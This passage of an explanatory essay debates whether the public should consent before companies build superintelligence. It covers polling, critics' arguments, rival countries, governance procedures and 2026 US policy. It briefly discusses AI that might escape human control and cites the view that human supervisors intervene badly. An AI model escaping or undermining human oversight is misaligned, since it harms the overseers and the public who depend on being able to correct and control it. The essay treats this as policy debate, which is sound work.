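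Americans are also unusually worried. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked its question about AI in daily life. In the median country in that 2025 survey, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, and in South Korea only 16 per cent were. The closest foreign parallel on superintelligence itself is a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,300 adults in Britain for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. In that poll, 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The American result is therefore not unique, but two rich English-speaking countries don't represent the world's population.

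### Opposition and use

Americans were using AI more even as most told pollsters it was advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24 per cent used them every day. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33 per cent used them. In the 2026 survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12 per cent of adults both used chatbots and held that view, and the true figure is probably much higher.

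People can use chatbots and oppose building AGI without being hypocritical. They use a chatbot because it helps them, and 30 per cent of adults said it made them more productive, while 5 per cent said it made them less productive. Their use is good evidence that they value the product they have but, as Samuel argues, it is not good evidence that they consent to superintelligence.

Stated opposition is better evidence on AGI because pollsters have at least asked about it, but people who told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should wait did not have to give up a chatbot or a possible cure in return. Daily AI users, who have more to lose, were somewhat keener on AI. Among them, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, though heavy regulation was still more popular.

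## How have others answered the essay and its question?

Samuel's essay drew almost no published response. A blog reposted it in full without comment, and an automated summary is online, but nobody seems to have written a signed rebuttal. The question she raised has had far more attention. Writers on every side have argued about it since early 2024, though not in reply to her.

### Others who want the public to decide

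Eight months before Samuel's essay, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former Biden White House adviser Alex Pascal made much the same case in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They complained that the public debate had covered only guardrails for AGI, not whether people wanted it at all. They accepted that AI companies had asked the public for advice and that some of it had improved their products. But "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", they wrote, because whoever invites the advice also decides what it may be about. A company can ask its users how a chatbot should discuss religion without asking whether it should train a more powerful one. If the public in democracies did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

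They also give a reason for public permission that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, which Samuel does not do. AGI that outperforms most people at every cognitive task would probably outperform them at governing too. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to let it carry out their rules, then write them, and eventually choose their priorities. In *AGI and Democracy*, a version published at Harvard a month later, they added that this deference might be irreversible. They don't expect human supervisors to prevent it, since people who step in only at critical moments tend to do so badly.

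Lazar and Pascal's prediction may be wrong, because people sometimes refuse to hand decisions to whoever would make them best. Courts still use juries, for example, though few people think twelve strangers are the most accurate way to reach a verdict. But if the prediction is right, a vote for AGI might be the last important decision the public makes.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, is much angrier. In the 2026 Truthdig piece, Torres calls building superintelligence without the public's consent "a form of tyranny". Torres recalls that Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. Altman said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Torres calls the promise a lie, though outsiders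 can't tell whether it was a lie or a plan OpenAI abandoned. Either way, Altman had understood Samuel's objection eight years before she made it. Torres also imagines a fertilizer company whose chief executive announces that a new compound might kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop him, and it is hard to see why they should treat an AI company that says something similar more gently.

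The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A majority of the public couldn't lift the ban without scientists' agreement, which would give some protection to people whom a reckless majority might outvote. The statement doesn't specify whether a poll, an election or an act of Congress would count as buy-in.

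The statement's vagueness annoyed Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who signed the statement, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By his account, Ball thought that any real policy behind the words "would not feel nice to sign". Ball thought that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, while coordination would give some global body nearly unchecked power. He also didn't see how safety research could continue if nobody could build a system until someone had proved it safe.

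The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that child labour is far easier to police. Others pointed out that governments already ban dangerous technologies without an all-powerful enforcer. Chemical weapons inspectors, for instance, have no army. Whether inspectors would be enough for superintelligence depends largely on how much computing power is needed to build it, which could fall.

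### Whose democracy?

The blogger Andy Masley is suspicious of the habit of calling AI undemocratic. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he asks readers to imagine a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and they will probably lose the vote. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, in which a majority imposes its idea of the good life on everyone else. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people control over how they are governed but stops them from overriding one another. If a quarter of the public likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, he thinks the product should obviously be allowed to exist.

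He suspects many people who invoke democracy against AI are presenting their own values as the people's. When they say nobody is asking for data centres, they leave out the many Americans who use chatbots every day. He also doubts they would like what the public chose. He quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an ethics board of nine outsiders that Google once set up. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. A vote of all humanity would include many people with views like hers.

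Masley's criticism fits Torres well. Torres writes throughout about what "we" want, and presents "us" as disliking chatbots, data centres and most of what AI companies make. The criticism fits Samuel less well, because she is happy for people to keep their chatbots. Masley also makes an exception that covers her main concern. He worries about "existential" risks that "citizens never signed up for", and compares them with a neighbour's access to nuclear weapons, which he thinks the public may control. So the two probably agree about superintelligence as its builders describe it. However, his mosque example counts against her proverb, much as Nozick's example of a marriage proposal does.

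### Is superintelligence coming at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that Samuel takes from the companies and object to treating AI as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent being. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades as people and institutions slowly learned to use them. In their view, society will have time to adapt to AI and doesn't need to vote on it, just as it didn't need to vote on electricity.

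They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, such as better computer security. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that attempts to restrict who has advanced AI are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint.

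Mowshowitz points out that the sceptics who objected most loudly to the 2025 statement mostly didn't expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own account a sensible ban on it would hardly affect anyone in that time. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because superintelligence would grow out of the AI that companies already sell. Officials would have to monitor ordinary AI development to enforce the ban, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object to that.

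A better answer is that nobody can be sure the sceptics are right. The philosopher Dan Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) he says it would be wrong to dismiss the idea of imminent superintelligence, because many well-informed people take it seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records. Recent events have also cast doubt on confident predictions about what AI can't do. In late 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, took this as a warning that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had thought to list. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that their claim is about how fast society changes, and that replacing the world's cryptography will take years.

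If they are right, Samuel can no longer rely on the danger to life, which is the strongest reason for asking the public first, but she still has other reasons. O'Sullivan thinks powerful people use talk of superintelligence to turn questions about jobs, bias and accountability into abstract puzzles, and still objects to leaving those questions to a few technologists. But jobs and bias call for ordinary regulation rather than a public decision on whether AGI should exist.

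### What if a rival builds it first?

The argument that worries politicians most is that restraint at home would leave superintelligence to someone worse. If Americans voted against it and their companies stopped but China's didn't, Americans would still face the same risk of death, with less influence over the technology and perhaps under the power of an authoritarian state. Amodei has argued along these lines that "we should arm democracies with AI".

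The technology critic Tristan Harris, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that neither country wins if it builds something much smarter than itself that it can't control. He thinks an agreement is possible, and notes that President Xi asked for his last meeting with President Biden to include a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. But that commitment requires very little sacrifice from either country, as keeping warheads out of orbit did, so it is weak evidence that they would give up superintelligence.

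*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits, and inspections might expose secrets. The treaty would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, though its authors think the risk would be greater if the world carried on as now.

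The danger from rivals is a reason for voters to think hard before they refuse, and it might well persuade them to agree. But it doesn't justify letting a company decide for them. Governments usually decide how to respond to foreign threats, and a company that profits from the race is a poor judge of whether it is necessary. The danger does count against a slow procedure, because a rival may decide to build superintelligence while a country spends three years deliberating.

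### Clark's answer in 2026

Clark had another chance to answer his own question in March 2026, when Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, asked him for "a robust defense of why this is the private sector's job". Thompson wasn't satisfied to hear that AI resembles a factory that can make anything. Clark replied that Anthropic had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to test how much its models understood about nuclear technology, so that it could avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. He thinks a company should find the abilities that don't belong on the open market and then work with the government to remove them.

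That is a sensible account of how to sell AI safely, but Clark didn't answer Thompson's question about why a private company should own the factory. The distinction between the factory and its products also doesn't work for the danger Samuel has in mind. A company can stop its model from explaining how to build a bomb, but if the model itself might escape human control, there is no separate product to withhold. Clark did call for "a much larger societal conversation" about how to govern the technology. But Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $20 billion in about three months, so a company that waited for the conversation to finish would give up a lot of money.

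### How could anyone ask the public?

Most people who want public permission say little about how to get it. The main options differ in who decides and whether the decision is binding.

| Procedure | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Yes, within one country | Foreign developers are out of reach |
| Treaty | National governments | Yes, for countries that join | Rivals may stay out or cheat |
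| Referendum | Voters in one country or state | Depends on its constitution | Answers depend heavily on the wording |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen by lot | Usually not | Politicians can ignore it |
| Global consultation through AI platforms | Whoever takes part, worldwide | No | The companies control the channel |

Legislation is the most ordinary of these. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the British House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence early in the year. The Lords are unelected and their debate was not binding, but a vote in the House of Commons or in Congress would be full democratic authorisation. A treaty would cover more countries, though some of the governments signing it would represent people who have never been able to vote them out.

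A referendum is the most direct way to ask the public, but the United States has no procedure for a national one. It would also combine several questions into one. A voter who wants superintelligence once it is safe, roughly the view a third of Americans gave pollsters in 2025, could not express that with a yes or no.

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. It deals better than a referendum with the complaint that the public is ignorant, because its members have time to learn. Ireland used both methods. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended legalizing abortion, and a referendum in 2018 approved the change by about two to one. But the Irish already had a clear idea of what abortion was, and the result applied only to them.

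The political theorist Hélène Landemore has long defended assemblies of this kind. In Rost's summary, she holds that ordinary people with varied ways of thinking can reach better decisions together than individual experts do. In 2026 she proposed consulting the whole world through AI platforms, which Lazar and Pascal would presumably call an input. More than a billion people already use these platforms, so this would be by far the cheapest way to hear from the farmer in Kenya whom an American law would leave out. However, the companies putting the question to the public would have a great deal to gain from a yes, and people who avoid AI, perhaps because they object to it, would be the hardest to reach.

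### What exists at the end of 2026

The United States has come closest to requiring permission, though from the government rather than the public. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which officials can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October Lawfare, a site about law and national security, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The officials answer to an elected president, which gives the system some democratic basis. But Congress never voted for it, and it governs the release of models rather than the decision to build them. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information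 on AI Testing Framework*, that the public couldn't find out how the system worked.

That same month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and, like Samuel, quotes company leaders' own warnings about the danger. If the suit succeeds, a judge will have stopped the companies by applying a statute that elected legislators wrote for other purposes. Some members of the public would get the result they want, but the public would not have made the decision.

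On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a bigger concession than any OpenAI's leaders had made when Samuel wrote, but the companies would still set the limits.

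They could also abandon them. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives an example of how company policies change. Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in May 2024, and the company announced its approach to advertising in January 2026. Amodei has set out five things he thinks AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz. A law would at least put the decision before people whom voters can remove. None of the other measures lets the public decide whether to build superintelligence.

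### Samuel's later essay

Samuel returned to the subject in Vox on 17 December 2025 with *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*. She begins with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about a legal question and works miracles to prove his point. A voice from heaven then declares him right. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overrules both Eliezer and the voice.

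In 2024 Samuel asked whether companies may build a god without permission. Now she asks whether anyone should want one, even if it were perfectly good. She put the question to two men who share the rabbis' names. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but he would still like a safe one to exist eventually. It would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and act on that. He was broadly comfortable with letting it decide even whether to drop a bomb, provided about 80 per cent of humanity would strongly and consistently agree. Yoshua Bengio rejected the idea, telling her that human preferences come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so even a godlike intelligence "could not decide for us what we want".

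Yudkowsky's scheme would, in a way, consult everyone alive, which no election has done, but it would rely on a machine's estimate of what people would have said instead of asking them. Rost makes a related point, borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In the Talmud essay, Samuel also raises a worry missing from the earlier one, that Yudkowsky's machine could become a "tyranny of the majority" with no escape for people who disagree. A worldwide vote to build superintelligence could also leave the losing side with no escape.

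Her new argument is also in tension with the old one. If handing our decisions to a machine would rob life of meaning, as a researcher she interviewed says, then the public has a reason to refuse even safe superintelligence, and perhaps shouldn't be free to accept it on behalf of people not yet born. The story doesn't settle who should decide, either, because the majority that overruled the voice from heaven was a majority of scholars, who didn't consult the rest of the people.
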